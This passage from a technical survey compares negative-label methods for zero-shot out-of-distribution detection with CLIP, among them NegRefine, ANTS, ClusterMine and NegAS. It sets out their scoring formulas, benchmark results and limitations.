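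Four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced almost the same average, between 30.0% and 30.3%. A small model therefore appears to be good enough for detection, although these averages don't measure how many of its individual answers were right.

The comparison with CSP slightly favors NegRefine because both methods used 15% of the candidate words. If each had used its best share, NegRefine would have had 29.7% and CSP 33.0%, a difference of 3.3 points. NegRefine also had the lowest average with each of the nine CLIP models that Ansari and colleagues tried.

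When known and unknown classes both came from ImageNet, NegRefine's benefit depended on the number of known classes. With 99 ID classes and ten OOD classes, NegRefine had an FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 44.4% for CSP and 52.9% for NegLabel. With ten ID classes, CSP did better than NegRefine by about half a point. When there are fewer ID names, a negative label is less likely to match one by mistake.

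### Correcting for false negatives statistically

Peng and colleagues try to avoid judging individual words. They treat the dictionary as a mixture of positive labels, which are similar to at least one ID class, and true negative labels, which are similar to none. They don't need to know which group each word belongs to if they can estimate the average effect of the positive labels and subtract it.

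For a given image, let $E_{\mathrm{dict}}$ be the average exponential, $\exp(\cos/\tau)$, over the words of the dictionary, and let $E_{+}$ and $E_{-}$ be the averages over the positive and the true negative labels. If $q$ is the share of positive labels, then

$$E_{\mathrm{dict}}=q\,E_{+}+(1-q)\,E_{-},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_{-}=\frac{E_{\mathrm{dict}}-q\,E_{+}}{1-q}.$$

If the average is 5 over the whole dictionary and 8 over the positive labels, which make up half of it, the average over the true negatives is $(5-4)/0.5=2$. A detector that used all the words without correction would overstate the evidence against the known classes by a factor of 2.5.

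Peng and colleagues put the corrected average into the NegLabel score. With $P$ as the sum of the exponentials for the ID names and $\lambda$ as the total weight of the negative labels, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{P}{P+\lambda\,\dfrac{E_{\mathrm{dict}}-q\,E_{+}}{1-q}}.$$

The algebra is sound, but three quantities need estimates, and each estimate relies on an assumption.

- **The dictionary average.** Peng and colleagues use 12,000 WordNet words as a sample. They choose those whose 100 nearest neighbours among the words are closest, on the view that words in dense regions are the most representative. The theory, however, assumes a random sample.
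- **The average over the positive labels.** A zero-shot method has no list of positive labels, so Peng and colleagues imitate them by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the ID names.
- **The share of positive labels.** The user cannot measure $q$ without labelled data. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.5.

They also prove a bound on the error from using finite samples, and the bound shrinks as the samples grow. But it contains the factor $e^{3\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ multiplies the cosines. The experiments list $\kappa$ as 0.01, which is presumably the temperature, since multiplying the cosines by 0.01 would make all the exponentials nearly equal. A temperature of 0.01 corresponds to $\kappa=100$, and the bound on the logarithm of the score is then about $10^{64}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for the detector.

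### What the correction changes in practice

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 512 dimensions, which rotates a vector by about 1.3 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the original). The imitated positive labels are therefore almost copies of the ID names, and the estimate of $E_{+}$ is close to $P/K$, the average over the $K$ ID names.

The method divides its 12,000 words into 100 groups of 120, as NegLabel does, and averages the group scores. With $q=0.5$, $K=1000$ and $\lambda=120$, the score for one group simplifies to roughly

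$$S_g(x)\approx\frac{P}{0.88\,P+2N_g},$$

where $N_g$ is the sum over the words in the group. NegLabel uses $P/(P+N_g)$. Both scores depend only on the ratio of $N_g$ to $P$ and fall as it rises, so within a group they rank images in the same order. The correction can affect AUROC and FPR95 only through the averaging of groups, and there it acts like giving every word about 2.3 times its usual weight.

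It also does little about the false negative labels that motivated it. In the daisy photograph, "blue-eyed African daisy" adds about 300 times as much to the denominator of its group as the correction for "daisy" subtracts. A realistic sample of positive labels would include African daisies, but a slightly shifted copy of "daisy" is much too close to the original name to represent them.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless got better results than NegLabel with the same CLIP model on the usual four datasets. The first five columns show FPR95.

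| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 94.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.8% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 94.5% |

The average FPR95 also fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points with three other CLIP models, and it fell with two other English word lists. When the ID images came from ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, it fell from 43.2% to 38.7%.

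The improvement is real but probably comes mostly from the new choice of words. Peng and colleagues did not test the same 12,000 words without the correction, which would have settled the question. They do report that the results are stable over a wide range of values for $q$ and for the noise, as one would expect if the correction matters little.

They describe their results as the best so far, but their tables leave out CSP, which they discuss elsewhere. CSP's average FPR95 on the same four sets with the same CLIP model was 17.5%, about five points lower than theirs.

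### Comparing the two repairs

The published results do not show directly which repair is better:

| | NegRefine | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
| Negative labels | CSP's list after filtering, about 6,400 | 12,000 WordNet words |
| Prompt | CSP's averaged templates | "The nice {label}." |
| OOD sets | iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Clean, NINCO | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |
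| Average FPR95, NegLabel | 35.1% | 25.4% |
| Average FPR95, own method | 30.1% | 22.4% |

iNaturalist is the only OOD set used to test both repairs, and NegLabel already accepts fewer than 2% of its unknown images, so neither repair can improve the result much. SUN, Places and Textures contain ID objects, and detectors are penalised for recognising them, so these sets may understate the value of removing false negative labels.

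NegRefine has the stronger evidence that it fixes the intended fault, since removing identifiable bad labels lowers the error rate when nothing else changes. It also needs more computation. Filtering 8,500 labels takes up to about 76,000 short questions to the language model. Adding a known class requires a check for new subcategories, although the answers about proper nouns remain valid. At test time, CLIP must encode up to 25 new texts per image to compute the pair score, whereas NegLabel and CSP reuse stored text vectors. Ansari and colleagues do not report running times.

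The statistical method needs no language model and no extra encoding at test time. Its word list depends only on the dictionary, so a user can keep the same 12,000 words when the known classes change. NegLabel, CSP and NegRefine have to select their labels again.

NegRefine still leaves in some unsuitable negative labels. It checks whether a label is a subcategory of a known class or a proper noun, so a broader word such as "flower" passes both checks when the known class is "daisy". A synonym, or the name of something that often appears beside a known object, may also pass. The pair score can compensate for some of these labels.

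The pair score may also create a new error. Suppose an image shows an unknown fish on a dining table, and "dining table" is a known class. Adding "dining table" to the name of some other fish should describe the image better, which raises the score even though the main subject is unknown. Whether the detector should accept this image depends on the user's purpose. NINCO and Clean cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded images with ID objects even in the background.

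Near-OOD images remain the largest difficulty, and changing the model helps more with them than repairing the labels. NegRefine still accepts 62.0% of NINCO images with the standard CLIP model, and 44.7% with ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution, the CLIP model that did best in its tests. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that NegLabel accepts 47.1% of NINCO images without either repair, using a larger model than ViT-L/14 and 40,000 negative labels.

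## Negative labels generated for the task or updated during use

NegRefine deletes bad labels but cannot add the good ones that NegMining left out, such as "wolf" when "dog" is a known class. Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with "dog", 0.30 with "wolf" and 0.20 with the best of the distant words. Without "wolf" on the list, the NegLabel score is about 0.998 and the detector accepts the image, but adding "wolf" lowers the score to 0.02. A fixed list of distant words therefore works poorly on near-OOD images. It works well on far-OOD images, such as ferns when the known classes are animals, because detecting them doesn't require such an exact word.

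However, negative labels close to the known classes also lower the scores of known images. A photograph of a known dog might have a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.27 with "wolf", which lowers its score to 0.73. This problem grows with the number of known classes. An unknown image usually resembles only a few of 1,000 known classes, so negative labels similar to the other classes don't help detect it and can only lower the scores of known images.

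Grouping adds to the difficulty because the label "wolf" alone would hardly change an average over 100 groups. The detector needs many labels that fit the unknown images and few that fit the known ones.

### Look-alikes from a language model

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, get such labels from a language model before the detector sees any images. Their method, EOE, has a different prompt for each kind of unknown class:

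- For near-OOD images, the prompt requests a few classes that look like each ID class but come from a different domain.
- For far-OOD images, the language model first sorts the ID classes into broad categories, then proposes classes that look like these categories without belonging to them.
- For fine distinctions, such as between bird species, the prompt requests other species that are not on the list.

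The proposed labels don't have to name the actual unknown classes. In a test with ten known ImageNet classes, photographs of steam locomotives, an unknown class, matched the proposed label "submarine" better than they matched the name of any known class.

EOE computes softmax shares at $\tau=1$ over the ID names and the proposed labels together. Its score is the largest ID share minus a fraction $\beta$ of the largest share among the proposed labels:

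$$S(x)=\max_{k\in\mathrm{ID}}p_k-\beta\max_{j\in\mathrm{neg}}p_j,\qquad \beta=0.25.$$

As with MCM, a short approximation shows what this measures. At $\tau=1$, the score ranks images by roughly

$$s_{\mathrm{ID}}-\beta\,s_{\mathrm{neg}}-(1-\beta)\,\bar{s},$$

where $s_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{neg}}$ are the highest cosines in the two groups and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all labels. With $\beta=0$, the proposed labels affect only the average, and a single good match among hundreds barely changes it.

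The penalty improved average detection more than the extra labels did. With ImageNet-1k as ID, the average FPR95 on the usual four OOD sets was 42.8% for MCM, 37.5% with 500 proposed labels and no penalty, and 30.1% with the same labels and the penalty. A larger penalty of $\beta=0.5$ lowered it to 28.5%. On Textures, however, the error rose from 55.9% without a penalty to 75.0% at $\beta=1$. NegLabel's average of 25.4% is better, but EOE used one twentieth as many labels and did slightly better on SUN and clearly better on Places.

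The gains on similar classes were smaller. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, three proposed labels per class lowered FPR95 from 5.0% to 4.2%, whereas the true OOD class names lowered it to 0.2%. Using only one proposed label per class raised it to 7.4%.

EOE fits the zero-shot definition because it needs only the ID names and pretrained models. It does not learn from test images, so their number and order make no difference. But it depends on the language model's knowledge of the ID classes, and the user needs some idea of what the unknown images will be to choose a prompt. Cao and colleagues acknowledge both limits and report that EOE still beat MCM in most cases when they used the far-OOD prompt for every task. Researchers have also applied the approach to graphs, where a language model generates possible names for the unknown classes of nodes (pseudo-OOD labels).

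### Remembering test images

AdaNeg (2024) adapts NegLabel while the detector is in use. According to *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it stores test images in a memory, computes a score from them and combines this with the text score. The stored images can represent an unknown class that no word in the dictionary describes well.

On the usual four OOD sets, AdaNeg lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 18.9%. It more than halved FPR95 on SUN, from 20.5% to 9.5%, but barely changed it on Places. CSP, whose labels stay fixed, had a slightly lower average FPR95 of 17.5%, but AdaNeg had the higher AUROC.

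Zhu and colleagues list AdaNeg among the zero-shot methods because it needs no labelled images and no training. It does not meet the stricter definition, which allows only a pretrained model and the ID names, because it gets some of its information about the unknown classes from the test images. This approach is called test-time adaptation.

### Turning test images into negative labels

ANTS, by Zhu and colleagues, also learns from test images but converts what it learns into text. They argue that AdaNeg's mixture of image and text scores is less reliable because CLIP's image and text vectors are not directly comparable. ANTS starts with NegLabel's words and replaces them with two lists of negative labels written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images.

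One list describes images that are probably unknown. To select them, ANTS computes the NegLabel score of past test images, discards those with a score of at least 0.9 and keeps the lower-scoring half of the rest. It then prompts LLaVA to describe each remaining image in fewer than eight words, without using the ID name that CLIP assigned to it. LLaVA sometimes exceeds the limit, and its descriptions, such as "A boat on water under a cloudy sky," average 8.4 words.

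The other list contains look-alikes, as in EOE, but only for some of the known classes. ANTS counts how many past test images CLIP has assigned to each known class and keeps the 8% of classes with the most images, or 80 of the 1,000 in ImageNet. LLaVA receives an image with its assigned class and proposes five other classes that resemble both. For one NINCO image, the proposed label "quesadilla" received 95% of the softmax probability and the known class "burrito" about 0.1%.

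This count includes known images as well as unknown ones. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images for every class, so an unusually high count for one class probably includes unknown images. In ordinary use, some known classes are more common than others. If half of the images showed dogs, ANTS would mostly select dog breeds, even if all the unknown images showed vehicles.

The final score combines the NegLabel scores from the two lists:

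$$S=\lambda\,S_{\mathrm{desc}}+(1-\lambda)\,S_{\mathrm{sim}},\qquad
\lambda=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}.$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{desc}}$ is the score from the descriptions, $S_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the score from the look-alikes, and $a$ and $b$ are their respective averages over the images that ANTS classifies as unknown. The list with the lower average gets more weight. If $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$, the descriptions get a weight of 0.6. The weight approaches 0 or 1 only if one of the lists rejects almost nothing. Every image in a batch gets the same weight, so when a stream mixes ferns with unknown dog breeds, the weight is a compromise between the two.

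Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of ANTS separately on the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet-1k as ID:

| Negative labels | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's words | 68.2% | 27.3% |
| Descriptions, without selecting likely unknown images | 74.5% | 43.9% |
| Descriptions of likely unknown images | 73.7% | 19.2% |
| Look-alikes of all known classes | 74.4% | 53.8% |
| Look-alikes of the selected 8% | 63.1% | 23.4% |
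| Both lists, equal weights | 62.1% | 21.7% |
| Both lists, adaptive weight | 61.0% | 15.4% |

The descriptions improved far-OOD detection but made near-OOD detection worse than NegLabel's. A short sentence about a furry animal on grass fits a known dog as well as an unknown one. Using look-alikes of all the classes did worse than NegLabel on both groups, while using look-alikes of only 8% of the classes improved both. This supports the argument that close labels help only near the classes that unknown images resemble.

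On the usual four OOD sets, ANTS had an average FPR95 of 11.2%, compared with 14.7% when Jiang and colleagues gave CLIP the true names of the unknown classes. This may be because a sentence such as "Icebergs floating in the water" can describe a particular photograph better than the official name of its category. Part of the advantage could also come from errors in the benchmark. Many Places images contain ID objects, and descriptions of those images help the detector reject similar images, which the benchmark counts as correct. On Places, Cao and colleagues got 13.2% with the true names, better than the 20.2% for ANTS.

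ANTS averages 2.84 milliseconds per image, only slightly more than NegLabel's 2.61, because it rarely calls LLaVA. Each description takes 73 milliseconds to write, but descriptions add only 0.18 milliseconds to the average, which implies about one description per 400 images. At that rate, a stream of 60,000 images would produce about 150 descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with the stated list size of 10,000.

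Zhu and colleagues call ANTS zero-shot because it involves no training. Like AdaNeg, it goes beyond the strict definition by using unlabelled test images.

### Short, ordered and all-ID streams

A detector that learns from test images can give the same image different scores at different times, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images at the start may accept fewer later. Benchmarks that pool the scores of a whole stream do not show when this happens.

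ANTS should perform much like NegLabel in a short stream, because both of its lists begin with NegLabel's words. Once it has found a few suspicious images, its list of sentences could become too narrow, because LLaVA describes the same images repeatedly when there are fewer images than sentences needed. With 100 images, each would supply about 100 of the 10,000 sentences, and the list would cover only those 100 scenes.

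The order of the images could matter because both the labels and the weight depend on earlier images. Zhu and colleagues tested near-OOD images from NINCO followed by far-OOD images from Textures, then the reverse, and report that ANTS did well in both orders. These tests do not show what happens when a long run of known images comes before the first unknown one.

A stream of only known images is a harder case because ANTS always treats half of the images with a score below 0.9 as unknown. If 5% of 10,000 known images scored below 0.9, ANTS would use about 250 of them to generate negative labels. LLaVA's descriptions must leave out the ID name that CLIP assigned, but a description such as "a dog in the snow" would still fit other known dogs and lower their scores. With a fixed threshold, the detector would then reject more known images.

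Some evidence suggests that ANTS tolerates such mistakes. Its far-OOD AUROC was 96.1% when known images made up 10% of the images it treated as unknown, 95.8% at 50% and 93.6% at 90%. Even the last figure is close to NegLabel's. But the stream in these tests contained some unknown images. If a stream contains none, AUROC and FPR95 are undefined, and the relevant measure is how many known images the detector rejects at a fixed threshold.

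AdaNeg presumably faces similar risks, since its memory helps only if the images it stores as unknown really are unknown. *ClusterMine* lists a sequence of OOD images as an extra requirement of AdaNeg.

### Finding the known concepts in a collection of images

ClusterMine changes the positive labels instead of the negative ones. It starts with unlabelled ID images and no class names. In the ImageNet experiments, it sorts the images into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and finds the best-matching WordNet word for each image. The most common word in each cluster becomes a positive label, and all other WordNet words become negative labels.

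Several clusters can get the same word, so the 4,000 clusters produce only about 1,500 positive labels. These include 76% of the official ImageNet names. The detector then uses NegLabel's score without dividing the negative labels into groups.

The main test used ViT-H, a much larger CLIP model than the usual ViT-B/16, and six OOD sets with relatively few ID objects:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
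| MCM | 92.5% | 35.2% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 words | 89.3% | 42.2% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 words | 92.3% | 35.3% |
| Official names with the remaining dictionary | 93.1% | 32.0% |
| PosMine | 94.5% | 26.4% |
| ClusterMine | 94.6% | 25.3% |

With its usual 10,000 words, NegLabel did worse than MCM, which uses no negative labels, but its results differed greatly between OOD sets. It accepted 2.5% of the unknown images on the plants of iNaturalist, compared with 16.2% for MCM, and 55.7% on ImageNet-O, compared with 41.2%. ImageNet-O, like SSB-hard, takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so NegMining had probably removed many of their names. Restoring them would explain why the longer lists did better.

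This comparison uses a modified version of Jiang and colleagues' NegLabel. The experiments left out grouping, which lowered AUROC on this model, and used different prompt templates. Templates alone changed NegLabel's results considerably in the original tests. The advantage over NegLabel still held for all 12 CLIP models in the study.

Most of ClusterMine's improvement seems to come from using images to choose positive labels. PosMine, a simpler version without clusters, did almost as well by keeping every word that is the best match for at least 100 ID images. Merely adding positive labels did not help. Adding the 500 words closest to the official names raised FPR95 from 32.0% to 32.8%.

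ClusterMine is not zero-shot, because it replaces the class names with a collection of ID images. It does not learn from the test stream, so a short or ordered stream does not cause problems. It does depend on the quality of the collection. If unknown images got into the collection and formed their own cluster, ClusterMine would add their name to the known concepts.

### How large the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD remains

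Zhu and colleagues compared several of these methods on OpenOOD with CLIP ViT-B/16, and *ClusterMine* includes results on the same datasets with a ViT-B model. The near-OOD figures are averages over SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD figures are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Method | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOE | 82.9% | 46.7% | 66.9% | 89.1% |
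| NegLabel | 68.2% | 27.3% | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| AdaNeg | 67.5% | 17.3% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| ANTS | 61.0% | 15.4% | 82.2% | 96.5% |
| ClusterMine | 61.3% | 38.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% |

AdaNeg's memory lowered the far-OOD error by ten points and the near-OOD error by less than one. EOE's labels, which resemble the known classes, did worse than NegLabel's, which are distant from them, even on near-OOD images, where similar labels should help most. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the number of known classes, because many labels that resemble one of 1,000 classes also match images of known classes.

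ANTS, with both of its lists and the adaptive weight, had the best average in all four columns, but it accepted about three in five near-OOD images. On NINCO, it accepted 59.2% of images, compared with 54.0% for ClusterMine and 62.0% for NegRefine. NegRefine used no test images, so learning from the stream helped only slightly there.

ANTS also appears to improve detection when there are few known classes, but one of these comparisons is doubtful. With ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, ANTS had an FPR95 of 8.9%, compared with a listed 14.6% for NegLabel. Jiang and colleagues had reported 4.6% for NegLabel on the same sets, which would make ANTS the worse of the two.

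Better labels can't remove all of the error. Cao and colleagues split 200 bird species into 100 known and 100 unknown ones. MCM had an FPR95 of 83.6% and EOE 74.7%. Even with the true names of all the unknown species, the FPR95 was 61.2%, so much of the error comes from CLIP's limited ability to tell similar birds apart. A larger model helped ClusterMine more than any change of labels in the table, lowering its error on NINCO from 54.0% with ViT-B to 30.3% with ViT-H.

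### Negative labels inside an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names the object. One image may contain both known and unknown objects, so each box needs its own OOD score. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) adds negative labels to two detectors that compare image regions with text, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO.

A language model proposes several hundred labels for objects that look like the known ones. NegAS keeps those that resemble the average image of at least one known class, then selects the 20 that are furthest from all the known class names. For each box, it subtracts the highest probability of any negative label from the highest probability of any known class. YOLO-World gives each label an independent probability, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. A box with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.3 for the best negative label scores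 0.5, while one with 0.6 and 0.7 scores −0.1.

NegAS also uses the negative labels in training, to emphasise background regions that may contain unknown objects. The detector learns not to assign a known class to those regions. This training changes only the vectors of the text prompt.

With the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC data set as ID, the FPR95 values for YOLO-World were:

| Method | COCO as OOD | OpenImages as OOD |
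|---|---|---|
| MCM's score | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| NegLabel's score | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| NegAS's score | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Full NegAS, with training | 9.9% | 23.3% |

In the first three rows, the detector had no further training, so the scoring rule helps on its own. Full NegAS also lowered Grounding DINO's error from 11.7% to 7.2% on COCO and from 33.4% to 24.3% on OpenImages.

NegAS is not zero-shot, since training requires ID images with marked objects, and even the version without training uses ID images to filter the labels. It does not adapt to test images, so their order has no effect.

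Zhang and colleagues conclude that labels from a language model work better than words selected from a dictionary in NegLabel's way. Their results for different numbers of labels support this less clearly (all values are FPR95 for the trained detector):

| Labels | COCO, language model | COCO, dictionary | OpenImages, language model | OpenImages, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 12.7% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
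| 5 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 13.7% | 40.6% | 45.0% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 15.5% | 12.0% | 38.2% | 40.8% |

On OpenImages, the language model's labels were better than the dictionary's for every number of labels tested, but usually by only three to five points. The 19-point advantage occurred only with 20 labels and nearly disappeared with 30. On COCO, the dictionary's labels were about as good or better for every number except 20. The main results for NegAS all use 20 labels, so they may overstate how well a new set of generated labels would perform.

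## What the score requires of the model and the data

NegLabel's score needs only a list of similarities, so the formula also works for data other than photographs. But its success with photographs depends on five conditions, which concern the encoders, their training data, the names, the kind of shift and the threshold. Experiments can test each condition, and many such experiments exist for images, but most change several things at once.

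### Distances between texts must predict distances between texts and images

NegMining chooses words by their distance from the class names, which works only if a word far from "dog" is usually also far from photographs of dogs. CLIP's training does not enforce this directly. *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations* (2025) points out that the training objective mainly contrasts images with texts, not texts with each other. Distances between texts still become informative, because texts that belong to different images have to match different image vectors.

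This kind of training also leaves the image vectors and the text vectors in two separate clusters, which is known as the modality gap. A plot in *GP-Adapter* (2026) shows a systematic offset between the clusters. The gap is consistent with the low cosine similarities between CLIP's image vectors and their matching text vectors.

An offset of this kind need not harm the detector. Suppose that all text vectors share the same component along one direction $c$ and differ only in the rest:

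$$e_k=a\,c+b\,u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is at right angles to $c$, and $c$, $u_k$ and the image vector $h$ all have length 1. Then

$$\cos(h,e_k)=a\,(h\cdot c)+b\,(h\cdot u_k),\qquad \cos(e_i,e_k)=a^2+b^2\,(u_i\cdot u_k).$$

For a given image, the term $a\,(h\cdot c)$ is the same for every label, so it multiplies every exponential in the NegLabel score by the same factor, which cancels. The term $a^2$ raises all similarities between texts equally, so NegMining still ranks the words in the same order.

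The gap matters when it differs between labels. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with its class name and 0.26 with the only competitive negative label, which gives a score of 0.88 at $\tau=0.01$. Lowering both cosines by 0.05 leaves the score at 0.88, but lowering only the class name's cosine reduces it to 0.05. CLIP's tendency to give specific names higher cosines, which made "blue-eyed African daisy" score above "daisy", is one such uneven difference.

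Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that the gap is a structural limit on text-based detection. They consider the class vectors that would best classify a set of labelled images and prove that each is a weighted combination of the image vectors. A text vector may have a part outside the space that the image vectors span, and that part cannot match the best class vector. If $r_k$ is the part of $e_k$ inside the space, the total squared distance between the text vectors and the best class vectors is at least

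$$\sum_k 2\,\bigl(1-\lVert r_k\rVert\bigr).$$

Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts and better negative labels cannot remove the gap. The bound only weakly supports this on the usual benchmarks, because CLIP-B/16's vectors have 512 dimensions and a few thousand varied images will normally span all of them. In that case $r_k$ equals $e_k$ and the bound is zero. With fewer images the bound can be positive, but the part of a text vector outside the space the images span does not affect its dot product with any of them. If every label loses the same share of its length, the effect is the same as raising the temperature slightly.

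One method starts with NegLabel's text vectors and moves them towards image vectors during use. It uses test images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 to adjust the vectors of the known classes, and images with a score of at most 0.05 to adjust those of the negative labels. On the usual four OOD sets, this lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 12.8%. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 52.9% and AUROC rose from 75.2% to 85.8%.

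These gains don't isolate the effect of the gap, because the method also learns from the unlabelled test images which unknown classes occur. ANTS also learns from test images but keeps its labels as text, and its FPR95 was even lower on the usual four sets, at 11.2%. On the near-OOD sets its FPR95 was 61.0%, so moving the vectors may help most when known and unknown classes are similar.

*Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025) proposes that the gap causes detectors to accept more unknown images, because these may lie close to a known class name. Adding the average image vector of each known class improved detection with 100 ImageNet classes as ID. But those averages require ID images, so this test has a similar confound.

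For CLIP and ImageNet, distances between texts seem to work well enough on average for selecting negative words. NegMining's words gave a much lower error than random words, and Xu and colleagues gained only 1.3 points by using images to select the words.

The detector must also use the similarity measure the encoders were trained with. When Jiang and colleagues replaced cosine similarity between images and labels with L1 distance or KL divergence, the average FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 66.8% and 68.8%, respectively.

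### Pretraining must cover both the known and the unknown classes

A negative label helps only if the model connects the word with the right images. The formula shows what happens in the extreme case, when an image means nothing to the model and has the same cosine with every text. With $K$ known names and 100 negative labels per group, its score is

$$S=\frac{K}{K+100}.$$

This is 0.91 for 1,000 known classes and 0.09 for ten, so a detector with a long class list may accept an image that the model cannot interpret at all. The threshold used to reject the daisy photograph, for example, was also 0.91.

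Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel on several models trained on images and text, with the same settings for each. They used ImageNet-1k as the ID set and averaged the values over the usual four OOD sets.

| Model | Image encoder | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 92.97% | 30.70% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 93.67% | 27.92% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 94.47% | 24.81% |
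| AltCLIP, with a different text encoder | ViT-L/14 | 94.60% | 23.63% |
| GroupViT, designed to group image regions | GroupViT | 91.72% | 33.10% |
| ALIGN | EfficientNet-B7 | 90.76% | 39.66% |

Jiang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the settings suit many models. NegLabel works on all of them, but with ALIGN it accepts 61.0% of the unknown images from Places, compared with 32.2% with CLIP ViT-L/14. The table gives no MCM results for these models, so it doesn't show how much the negative labels contribute on each.

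This comparison is also not a clean test of coverage, since the models differ in architecture and size as well as in training data. Part of ALIGN's higher error could come from settings chosen for CLIP. *ClusterMine* set each model's temperature to one tenth of its pretraining value, but NegLabel with its usual 10,000 words still did worse than MCM on the large ViT-H model, so the usual settings may not work even with a stronger model.

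Tests with specialised classes show more directly how detailed the model's knowledge has to be. With 200 bird species as ID and the usual four OOD sets, NegLabel accepted only 0.13% of the unknown images, compared with 7.1% for MCM. It also stayed below 0.5% with car models, pet breeds and dishes as the known classes. These tests only require the model to tell the known classes from plants, scenes and textures. When Cao and colleagues instead used half of the bird species as unknown classes, CLIP accepted 61.2% of the unknown birds even when it was given their true names.

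Medical scans and satellite photographs are harder, because web captions may rarely describe them in the terms specialists use. The results above come from ordinary photographs and cannot be assumed to hold for these images. A user with some labelled examples can at least check whether the model assigns them to the right known classes. If it does not, there is little reason to trust its comparison of images with thousands of other words.

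### The classes need names, and the vocabulary must cover what lies outside them

Class names are often less reliable in practice than in benchmarks. *ClusterMine* notes that they can be incomplete or arbitrary in large collections, that hashtags often describe images poorly, and that fixed names can fit less well as the ID images change over time. If the text encoder represents a name poorly, all images of that class have a low similarity to it, and the detector may reject the whole class.

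Detection of unknown images depends on the vocabulary, and a poor word list can hurt results on some datasets much more than others. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with English Wikipedia titles, FPR95 rose from 35.6% to 47.5% on Places, but from 43.6% to 86.7% on Textures. Many titles name people, places and events, and probably few describe a surface as "striped" or "bumpy". On iNaturalist, FPR95 rose from 1.9% to 20.9% with English titles and to 47.2% with French ones. CLIP's weaker performance in French may have contributed to the French result.

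The size of the word list matters less. In *ClusterMine*, a version of NegLabel with up to 40,000 negative labels had an AUROC of 92.4% with a 20,000-word subset of WordNet, 92.3% with WordNet's nouns and adjectives, and 91.8% with a general list of about 270,000 words.

ClusterMine itself depends more on the list's contents because it also has to find the names of the known classes there. It recovered 76% of ImageNet's official names from WordNet but only 28% from the general list. Adding the missing official names to the general list raised its AUROC from 92.9% to 94.1%. A specialised task may therefore need a specialised word list, even if a general one is much longer.

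### The unknown inputs must differ in class, not only in appearance

A sketch of a dog is still a dog, so a detector of unknown classes should accept it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with four variants of ImageNet as the ID images and the usual four OOD sets:

- ImageNetV2 contains newly collected images of the same classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 classes.
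- ImageNet-A contains images that ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong.

| ID images | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 43.9% | 25.4% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.6% | 29.8% | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 70.1% | 27.4% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.7% | 20.6% | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 80.9% | 43.2% | 72.2% | 87.9% |

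MCM gets much worse with drawings and artwork, while NegLabel hardly changes. NegLabel's error is even lower on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, but the two aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-R has only a fifth of the classes. NegLabel's performance drops most on ImageNet-A, whose images are difficult rather than merely different in style.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to NegLabel's sum over all the known names, which tolerates confusion between known classes.

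*ClusterMine* offers a different explanation for drawings and artwork, where NegLabel had a slightly higher AUROC than ClusterMine. The paper attributes the advantage to NegLabel's use of the official class names, because selecting distant words did not cause it. But MCM also uses the official names and did much worse than both methods. Comparing images with many outside words therefore seems essential, whether or not NegMining selects the words.

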